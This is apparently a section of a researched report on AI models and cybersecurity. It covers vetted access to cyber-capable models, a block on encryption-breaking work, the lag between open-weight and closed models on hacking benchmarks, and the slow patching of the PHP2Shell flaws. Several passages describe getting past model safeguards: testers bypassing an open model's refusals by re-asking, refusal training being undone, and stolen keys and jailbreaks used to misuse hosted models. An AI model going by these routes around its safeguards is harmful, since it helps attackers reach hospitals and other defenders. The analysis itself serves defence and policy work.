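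Small firms have a similar problem. A security-testing firm without recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw can still get Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has been in business for a year and can show, among other things, that it has two certified testers. These requirements rule out many one-person firms.

The pump company employs no testers. It could hire a contractor, but the contractor would need separate approval from Anthropic to use this access for clients and would not be allowed to let clients prompt the model. The company is more likely to benefit from the maker of its gateway getting access and issuing a patch, which someone at the company would still have to install.

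Hospitals are in a better position, at least formally. Anthropic brought healthcare organisations into Glasswing in June and says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's Daybreak offers defenders $1 billion in credits. But hospitals also need staff to make use of these programmes. From 15 December, Anthropic requires every Defense Access organisation to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods and give up long-lived access keys. These rules are sensible, but a hospital whose IT department is already behind on patches will find them harder to meet than a bank.

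Countries without a leading AI company depend on decisions made elsewhere. The June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world, although many of those organisations make software or run services that other countries use. Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny its newest models to foreign nationals, and the company disabled them for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the security and technology industries. An electricity company outside the US that builds its defences around an American model has to allow for another shutdown. The US government also takes part in reviewing Specialized applications, which gives it a second way to control access.

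### Stolen accounts and dishonest employees

A vetted account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one because the model behind it refuses fewer requests. Providers therefore put much of their effort into securing accounts after approval. Anthropic has required Defense customers to replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works but can still leave enough time for an attack that takes three hours. OpenAI requires requests for GPT-6 Cyber to come from approved networks. This should stop more thefts, since a copied key won't work from the thief's own computer, but it won't stop an intruder who sends requests from a hijacked machine inside the customer's network.

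Resale is harder for a customer to hide than theft, because a provider that keeps records can look for traffic that doesn't match the work described in the customer's application. Anthropic requires customers to let it retain their data so that it can monitor misuse, but exempt organisations can use the programme with no data retained, at least for internal work.

An employee of a vetted firm who turns to crime has a real identity, a suitable job and permission to write exploits. Background checks catch people with a record, but not somebody who first becomes dishonest after being hired. Training a model to stay within its authorised targets doesn't help much, because the employee can lie about what is authorised. Caps on the number of users limit the risk at each firm, and an employer can check an employee's activity against its contracts more easily than the model's provider can.

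Widening access makes this problem larger even if the vetting stays equally good. Suppose one approved user in 10,000 will misuse the model, and each firm has 75 users. Fifty firms have 3,750 users, probably none of whom will misuse it. A thousand firms have 75,000 users, of whom seven or eight will on average. Saxe's demand for broad access therefore conflicts with the demand for tightly restricted access, and good monitoring is the main way to ease the conflict.

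### The block on breaking encryption

Since 8 December 2026, Anthropic has barred all customers, including those in its verification programme, from using Claude to develop new or improved ways to break widely used encryption. The decision came three days after Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption now in use online (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*). Both companies had said they would stop their models from helping to build attacks on encryption.

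The block runs on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It covers today's standard algorithms, their planned replacements and the mathematical problems that make them secure. Customers may still add encryption to an app or look for mistakes in encryption code. Anthropic expects the checks to affect fewer than 6 in 100,000 Opus sessions, but the burden falls heavily on a few people. The company warned that the checks may wrongly block work on designing new encryption or in related mathematics such as number theory. Cryptographers need to attack a new design to find out whether it is safe.

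Vetting works poorly for encryption because the usual test of good faith is whether a system's owner has agreed to the attack. Nobody owns an algorithm that the whole internet uses, so nobody can give that permission. A leak would also be unusually hard to repair. *Anthropic's new Claude safeguards explained* (Okeke, 2026) reports a US National Security Agency warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and no patch can protect data they have already copied. Even one dishonest user among thousands may therefore be an unacceptable risk.

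The rule restricts customers, but the companies found the flaws with their own models. Albert Castellana, whose firm GenLayer Labs works on encryption meant to resist quantum computers, asked Okeke why people should be comfortable with a company building something even more powerful with a model that is too dangerous for society. Eylam Milner of the software security firm Echo called the safeguards responsible but said they "buy time, not safety", because open models usually catch up with the leading companies in five or six months. On that estimate, somebody could do the forbidden work on an open-weight model by about June 2027. The US standards agency's current plan lets federal systems keep using the older algorithms until 2035.

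## Open-weight models and the time that safeguards buy

A provider can refuse requests only on its own model. If another developer publishes the weights (the numerical parameters) of a model that hacks just as well, an attacker can download that model and use it without going through the provider. The time for which safeguards on hosted models can delay attackers therefore depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

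### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model comes without the provider's classifiers and account monitoring. Users can often train away its refusals easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Attackers may not need to retrain the model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's test tasks, mainly ones about working out what a program does without its source code, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

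The developer of an open-weight model also cannot monitor how people use it or recall copies they have downloaded. When a provider learns of a jailbreak of its hosted model, it can block the jailbreak for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but attackers will keep the old one.

Hardware requirements restrict attackers a little. The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer, so many people pay a hosting company to run them. That company can monitor requests. But an attacker can look for a host that doesn't, or rent machines and run the model themselves.

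### Estimating the lag

To estimate the open-weight lag, researchers test an open model, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the time between the two releases. In July 2026 AISI did this for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, so the lag was four months. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the lag was almost seven months.

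AISI therefore put the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It is more confident in the short-task results than in the range results, because it has many short tasks and only a few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, got a similar answer in October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on an index of hacking ability and found that the best closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier. Epoch's estimate lies within AISI's range, so the two estimates don't show that the lag grew between July and October. They also come from different tests and different open models, and Epoch's single index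 hides differences between short and long tasks like those AISI found.

The lag in general ability seems to be shorter. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. That is the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a general index to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights.

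In AISI's hacking tests, the same model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, 148 days before Kimi's weights came out. The two lags for Kimi differ by more than a factor of two, partly because they measure different skills and partly because Raschka left out models that the public can't use. The lag also depends on which Kimi release is counted. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives a lag of about four and a half months, which is consistent with counting to Kimi's launch as a hosted model in October. The later date, when attackers could download the weights, is the one that matters for defenders.

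### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never reached the benchmark's highest level, where an exploit runs any code the attacker chooses. The strongest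 models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, though it was much better than GLM-5.2 at keeping a long attack going after setbacks.

The lag in these results depends on which milestone is used. Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones in April and Kimi K3 in July, a lag of less than four months. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one attempt in ten, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. In exploit writing, Kimi K3 had not yet reached the level that Mythos Preview showed in the spring, so the full lag could not yet be measured.

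A month before these tests, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was no longer possible to limit powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users. Kimi K3's results suggest that this is becoming true but was not yet true when he wrote it. In July, restricting the Mythos models still kept some hacking capability from attackers.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

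By December much of that advantage had gone. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests of both models on three ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and ran Kimi as Moonshot had released it.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
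| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Doing Life simulates a small company that follows basic security advice. Every machine runs antivirus software, and weaker login methods don't work. The attacker starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. Faisal reports that Kimi got to step 20 on average and Mythos 5 to step 19. In the advanced version, the attacker starts outside the network with no passwords and can reach only a website with a deliberate flaw. The machines behind the website have up-to-date patches. Mythos 5 got as far as step 21 in this version.

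Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better. With three successes in ten, Kimi's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The results support AISI's more modest conclusion that the two perform comparably on these ranges. AISI didn't test exploit development, Kimi K3's weakest area in July.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI needed no jailbreak, and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 for each success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version, both very small sums compared with a ransom. But the ranges had no defenders, and AISI warns that success on either version of Doing Life doesn't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

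In July, AISI had said that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that they can, at least in attacks on networks. Open models still lag by about as long as before, but the abilities they gain after that lag are now much stronger.

The next major capability to reach open models would be the ability to solve Zero Energy. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its Critical rating on 1 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If a lag of four to seven months holds, open models will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027 and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. The NCSC expects today's best closed capability to reach open models during 2027, which allows for a somewhat longer lag.

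### How much defenders can fix in time

A simple calculation shows what a lag of a given length is worth. Suppose a new hosted model can exploit flaws in 10,000 company systems. Defenders start repairs the day it appears and fix half of the remaining systems every *h* months. Attackers can do nothing until an equally capable open-weight model arrives *L* months later. The share of systems still exposed on that day is

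(1/2)^(L/h).

| Time to fix half the systems | 4-month lag | 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 63% | 50% |

The best of these cases still leaves 1,250 systems exposed, and the worst leaves about 6,300. The exposed share depends only on the ratio of *L* to *h*, so fixing systems twice as fast lowers it as much as doubling the lag. When defenders take six months to fix half the systems, lengthening the lag from four months to six lowers the exposed share from 63% to 50%. Keeping the four-month lag and halving the repair time lowers it to 40%.

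The most doubtful assumption is that repairs begin at once. If defenders start two months late, a six-month lag leaves them only four months for repairs. Many will start late because they can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported. Anthropic's Glasswing partners could begin searching their code in April, but the pump company has to wait for the maker of its gateway to find the flaw and write a patch.

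The calculation also assumes that organisations fix systems at a steady pace, whereas they tend to fix the easy ones first and may never get to some old ones. It leaves out new flaws and assumes that nobody misuses the hosted model, although jailbreaks and stolen keys already let some attackers misuse hosted models. All of these make the real position worse than the table shows.

Security fixes can even help attackers. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix in its public code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The fix reveals where the flaw is, so an attacker doesn't need a model that can find flaws by itself. For these flaws, the lag before open-weight models catch up is already over, so users' protection depends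 on how quickly they get the update.

One assumption errs the other way, because attackers may take a while to use a new model well, or may not need it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had come out as an open model in April. He had reasoned that GLM-5.3 was about as capable and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. By 30 October, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this claim but was "nervous about it".

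A month is too short a test, since attacks often take longer than that to be discovered. The rise in breaches that incident responders reported in November counts somewhat against his view. But the FBI found mostly DeepSeek's cheap Flash models in the attackers' copies of Artex, so the rise doesn't show what GLM-5.3 added.

### What could lengthen the lag

A thief who steals a hosted model's weights doesn't have to wait for a comparable open-weight model and can run the stolen one without the provider's classifiers. Developers can make theft harder by letting few employees read the weights and by limiting how much data can leave the machines that store them. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which is slow to copy out over a low-bandwidth connection. Weights can also leak after a developer shares them with people it trusts. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA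 model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

Better security would keep the lag from suddenly collapsing, but it wouldn't lengthen the 4–7 months that AISI measured, because that figure describes companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek publishing their own models.

Those companies may still learn from their rivals through distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. Providers can look for accounts that send questions in bulk, and their hacking safeguards may also limit what a distilled model learns about hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. The Decoder suggested that this could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at exploits than at ordinary tests.

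That is only a hypothesis about how Moonshot trained the model. It could explain why Epoch's lag is longer for hacking than for general ability, but so could the simpler possibility that open developers have put less work into hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success on Doing Life shows that any such protection is limited, at least for attacks on networks. A test of the model's exploit writing would be more informative, because blocked answers should leave the biggest gap there.

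The developer of an open model could also filter hacking material out of its training data. But hacking overlaps so much with programming that, as with hosted models, a filter could hardly remove hacking skill without also weakening programming skill. AISI warned, based on its work on protein models, that further training may undo such filtering. This matters far more for open models, because anyone can train them.

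In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker's attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights until those attempts achieve little. This is harder to apply to hacking, because customers who retrain a model to write better code also improve skills that an attacker needs. Ordinary refusal training has a discouraging record. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety, though it thinks a combination of methods could meaningfully reduce the risk.

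Filtering and tamper resistance also depend on developers being willing to use them, and Moonshot released a model that refused nothing in AISI's tests. The problem also extends beyond Chinese companies. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, was 175 days behind the best closed models in general ability.

An easier measure is for developers to delay publishing the weights. Moonshot planned to offer Kimi K3 as a hosted model for eleven days before publishing its weights, which gave AISI and CAISI time to test it and publish a warning. A longer delay would add to the lag. In the calculation above, one extra month cuts the number of exposed systems by 29% if defenders fix half of the remaining ones every two months, but by only 11% if they take six months to fix half.

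### What open models give defenders

Delaying or weakening open models also hurts defenders. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines, so no patient records or details of its network go to an outside company. It can also adapt the model to its systems. A volunteer who works under a pseudonym, or a security firm too small to pass Anthropic's checks for its Red Team tier, can use an open model without needing anyone's approval.

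Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that an organisation has downloaded, either. When the US government's order led Anthropic to disable its newest models in June, customers who had built their defences around them had to wait. An organisation that had downloaded an open model would have kept it. This permanence is valuable to anyone who depends on a model in an emergency, though it also makes a dangerous release impossible to undo.

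Open models can be much cheaper too. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro made less progress, but a small security team or an attacker could afford to run it on the team's systems every night.

Defenders already use these models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and that Cisco released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster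 than a hospital can.

Delangue's argument is strongest when one fix protects many people, as when Cisco's models find a flaw in widely used code and the code's maker sends out a fix automatically. Papadatos's argument applies better to the hospital, because its staff have to test and install each patch themselves. Antares doesn't shorten that work, and neither does delaying attackers' access to a model by six months.

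## Finding flaws and getting them fixed

Whatever time safeguards buy, defenders have to spend it repairing software. For the flaw in the pump company's gateway, a repair would take six steps:

1. Found: someone notices that a malformed request makes the gateway misbehave.
2. Confirmed: someone shows that the problem is real and that an attacker could use it.
3. Reported: the finder tells the manufacturer privately, with enough detail to reproduce it.
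4. Patched: the manufacturer's programmers change the code and check that nothing else breaks.
5. Released: the manufacturer publishes the patch, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.
6. Installed: someone at the pump company puts the patch on the gateway.

An attacker needs only the first two steps, and AI has sped those up the most. AI also drafts patches quickly, but it has helped much less with the rest of the work, in which people judge reports, choose between imperfect fixes and update machines.

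### Finding and confirming

The best-controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished in August 2025. Teams built systems that worked without human help on 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together, the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, or about four in five of those they found.

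The organisers could calculate these percentages because they knew which flaws they had planted. Nobody knows how many flaws a real browser contains, so a model that finds 81 new ones may have found most of them or very few. The organisers can also repair a planted flaw cleanly by taking it out again.

OpenAI has since published results on real software. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a chain of AI agents that searched the Linux kernel for flaws, checked each suspected flaw, tried to exploit it and drafted a patch. One run used $1.2 million of model time and produced patches for 948 flaws. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) put the cost at roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw. The system reproduced 1,724 flaws, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had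 exploited only 166 with the same set-up.

Not all 948 flaws were new discoveries, since people were already discussing a third of them in public, as Fadilpašić (2026) noted in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. The flaws let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. An attacker without an account would combine one with another flaw to break in from the internet.

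Testing 300 suspected flaws at $1,280 each would cost $384,000, which a large software company could afford but most volunteer projects could not.

GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. It also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought. OpenAI says Mozilla began adding fixes soon after receiving the reports. This is close to the best case for defenders, because Mozilla has paid staff and Firefox updates itself on most users' computers.

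Finding and fixing a flaw can also stop attackers who already know about it from using it. In spring 2026, two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that researchers had found with GPT-5.5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that five of the six teams entered against Firefox then withdrew. The timing suggests that several had been relying on that flaw, although teams also withdraw for other reasons. The same round of work turned up a 23-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

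### Reports that people still have to read

The security firm Trail of Bits works with OpenAI to repair open-source software through a joint programme called Patch the Planet. When the work began, the firm expected capable models to send a "firehose" of bug reports to already overstretched maintainers. The programme aims to find the flaws first and help fix them. It pairs engineers with more than 30 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026).

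PHP, a programming language that around 70% of websites use, is an example of how heavy the load of security reports has become. A small group of volunteers and contractors handles these reports. Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, the group published 15 CVEs and closed 106 other reports that turned out to be harmless, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). That is about eight reports a week, of which about one led to a published CVE, and the group still had a backlog.

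AI has made reports of flaws much easier to write than to check. Daubois, who works on the team, says that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real flaw. If a team can handle eight reports a week and receives twelve, it will have 104 unread after six months. If it reads them in order, it will take 13 weeks to reach a serious one that arrived last.

The PHP team uses AI to avoid this. OpenAI's Daybreak Red helps it test whether a claimed attack works, spot reports that share a cause and decide which to read first. But a person reproduces each problem, sets its severity and writes or reviews every patch. The team also issues its own CVE numbers, so it doesn't have to wait for GitHub, which issues them for many open-source projects and was taking weeks to review some reports.

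More fixes are getting through despite these delays. By September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and OpenAI said in June that it wanted its new tools to automate the whole repair as well as find flaws. The number of patches reflects how hard developers are working rather than how many machines have become safer.

### PHP2Shell from 2024 to October 2026

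In October 2026, two critical PHP flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, tested every step of this process. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, gives the fullest account of their discovery in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

Both flaws lay in how PHP recovers from errors. In the first, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave incomplete data behind, which PHP would later treat as valid. An attacker could use this to run code on some common server set-ups without logging in. In the second, an error could leave PHP pointing at memory from an earlier visitor's request, and a later request could then misuse that memory.

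A developer found the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, without these AI tools, while fixing a different problem reported by an outside audit. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit it, but nobody could find a way. Every fix also had a serious drawback. One might break existing websites, another might make servers easier to crash, and another would require changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

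AI-assisted audits supplied the missing proof. The foundation had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the full danger became clear only with a later audit, which the security firm Calif began on 30 July through Patch the Planet. A Calif researcher reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August.

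Three reports of the same attack in two weeks suggest that defenders can't count on a flaw staying secret. Calif and OpenAI were in the same programme, so their discoveries weren't as independent as they look. Still, if several teams of defenders could find the attack within days of each other, a capable attacker might have found it too.

The foundation made the fix its top priority, and it reached the public on 21 October, 71 days after the first reports. With AI, it took twelve days of work to settle whether the flaw mattered, which had been in doubt for years. People still had to weigh trade-offs between the possible fixes, and they worked around the clock, including weekends, to finish one.

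### The leak

The flaws stayed secret for most of those 71 days. The foundation gave the patch to large hosting companies and software distributors in advance, so they could protect their customers as soon as it became public. The companies involved wanted secrecy because AI models can turn news of a flaw into an exploit so quickly, as Krazit (2026) explained in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*.

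An embargo like this one gets harder to keep with every company that joins. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 companies (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and 63% with 100. But leaving companies out leaves their customers unprotected when the news breaks.

On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online. A forum user had helped to break the embargo without knowing about it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread and sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit, as Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The foundation brought the release forward by a day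 but could not release the fix sooner because it was still packaging it.

Early on 21 October the software supplier Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, released it to its customers. Attackers could now study the fix while almost everyone else was waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputed those reports.

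Amazon's evidence partly supports Lorenc, since it dates one attempted attack to 17 October. But Amazon couldn't tell whether that attempt would have worked on a real server. Chainguard's release protected its own customers a few hours sooner but raised the risk for everybody else, which isn't justified unless attacks are already succeeding on a large scale.

The official patch came out at 14:00 UTC. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs. Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

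### The attacks that followed

Much of what is known about the attacks comes from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract and record intruders. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports from Amazon, Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, and the security firm Dream. The firm OffSeq adds its own records in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

| Date | Who saw it | What they saw |
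|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon | One attempt against a decoy |
| 20–22 October | OffSeq | Attempts from nine addresses against decoys |
| 24 October | Karimi | An attacker running code on a decoy with unpatched PHP |
| 25 October | Dream | Traces of a campaign that had taken over 25 real servers |

OffSeq's decoys couldn't be exploited, so its records show only that people were attempting attacks. Karimi's records show that an attack could succeed outside a laboratory, but nobody had reported mass exploitation by the end of October.

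One reason is that the flaws were hard to use. In a video that Tsai cites, the computer scientist Steve Bagley explained that an attacker has to hit the same slot in the server's memory repeatedly. That works on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests disturb the order. The public exploits apparently didn't work, according to the security analyst Adrian Sanabria, and Calif and Trail of Bits kept their working ones private.

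The embargo also helped. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits it with getting fixes to the biggest hosting companies before most attackers knew what to look for. He also thinks defenders were lucky. The difficulty of the attack probably mattered more than the speed of patching, because a great many servers remained unpatched and attackers didn't take over many of those either.

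The 25 servers that Dream found make the picture less reassuring. The attackers, who appeared to be Chinese and to have used AI, combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in the operating system's kernel that gave them full control. Some of the servers belonged to an environment with links to the US government. An attacker could use flaws like the 948 in Linux in the same way, getting in through one and taking over with another. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an exploit that "ravages servers". That is a strong phrase for 25 machines, but these are only the ones that a single firm happened to find.

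PHP needed more repairs after the October patch. Two days after that patch came out, somebody made another PHP flaw public, and the fix was not due until the updates of 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). For 27 days, attackers could read about the flaw while users had no official patch. The November updates fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the original PHP2Shell fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). News of another flaw, phpAfterShell, came four days later. It reopened a similar route of attack when something interrupted PHP while it was overwriting a visitor's session data (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

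By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Few victims are known, but some of the precautions people took may be why. A fairer criticism is that everyone got the same warning, although a busy website at a large host was in much less danger than an old, quiet server that nobody maintained.

### What a patch gives away

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, as Lee's experiment with Firefox showed. They compare the software before and after the update, and the changed lines show roughly where the flaw is. For example, if the new version checks the length of a message before copying it, the old version probably fails when the message is too long. The attackers then work out what input reaches the flawed code and build an exploit to use against anyone who hasn't updated.

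When only the finished program is available, as with Chainguard's release, the attacker first has to reconstruct what the code does. All this used to take a specialist days or weeks, but AI models are good at it.

Developers can't avoid this by keeping patches secret, since users need them. They can shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it, or give the fix to large hosts first, as PHP did. Bundling many fixes into one update also makes the important change harder to pick out, though a model that can easily examine every change weakens that protection.

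In the PHP case, attackers were trying to exploit the flaw four days before the patch came out, and Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began shortly afterwards. An attack had succeeded on a decoy within three days of the patch's release, and researchers found the compromised servers within four. These times come from one pair of flaws that were unusually famous and unusually hard to exploit, so attackers may move faster with an easier one.

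### Installation sets the limit

Installing fixes takes far longer. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of known flaws in gateways and other devices at the edge of their networks during the year, and the median repair took 32 days. Those figures predate the strongest models, but while AI has made gateways much easier to exploit, it has done little to help get them updated. An organisation that took 32 days to install the October PHP patch would still have been exposed four weeks after Dream found the first compromised servers.

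Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get the patch, according to Greig. A separate count found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which 758,000, or 15%, showed versions too old to get updates from the PHP project. The 758,000 figure is a minimum because it includes only servers that reveal their version.

PHP also runs inside products whose owners may not know it is there. Sanabria lists old home routers, storage devices and the control pages of office equipment. The pump company's gateway might be one of these products. If so, the company would have to wait for the manufacturer to adapt the PHP patch, and a manufacturer that has stopped supporting the product may never do so. Sanabria considers such devices a low priority as long as they can't be reached from untrusted networks, but a gateway is meant to be reachable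 from the internet.

Before installation, the main bottleneck is the small number of people who can judge a bug report and write a safe fix. Whittaker writes that the foundation told Reuters PHP's bug reports were rising while its number of contributors stayed about the same. Money and better tools could relieve that shortage fairly quickly, because a project has to write each patch only once. But someone has to install the patch on every system, and do it again if the first version turns out to be incomplete.

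So installation is now the step that limits defence most, except where one organisation can update many systems at once. The hosting company DreamHost said it had applied the official PHP patch across its whole network by the day after the release. If DreamHost had hosted the pump company's website, the site would have been safe from the original PHP2Shell flaws before anyone at the company had heard of them, but someone would still have had to update the company's on-site gateway.

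## Arguments over whether attack or defence gains more

An AI model that finds software flaws can help both the companies that fix them and the criminals who exploit them. The offence-defence balance is how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders. The term comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by what the defender has spent on forces to hold it.

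In hacking, the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's gives a rough measure of the balance between attack and defence. Suppose a hospital spends $200,000 a year on security and the cheapest attack that would succeed costs $50,000, a ratio of one to four. If AI cuts the cost of the attack to $5,000, the ratio becomes one to forty. If AI also lets the hospital buy the same protection for $20,000, the ratio returns to one to four, with each side spending a tenth as much as before.

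Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He points out that the balance can refer not only to money but also to the damage attacks do, one country's power to threaten another, or the nuisance of remembering many passwords. AI could make extortion cheaper and sabotage harder at the same time. Lohn therefore doubts that the field has a single balance, and thinks it more useful to ask which way AI shifts each part of it.

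The answer also depends on the attacker. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the National Academies' report, said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that it used to take a fairly sophisticated attacker to launch a sophisticated attack. A model that removes this requirement gives the most help to people with little skill and less to a state agency that already employs experts and needs to stay hidden for months.

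### More searching helps attackers first

The balance can also change over time, even if attackers and defenders keep the same tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* what happens when both sides put in more effort. They compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall does little good because an invader can go round it, so building the other half far more than doubles the wall's usefulness.

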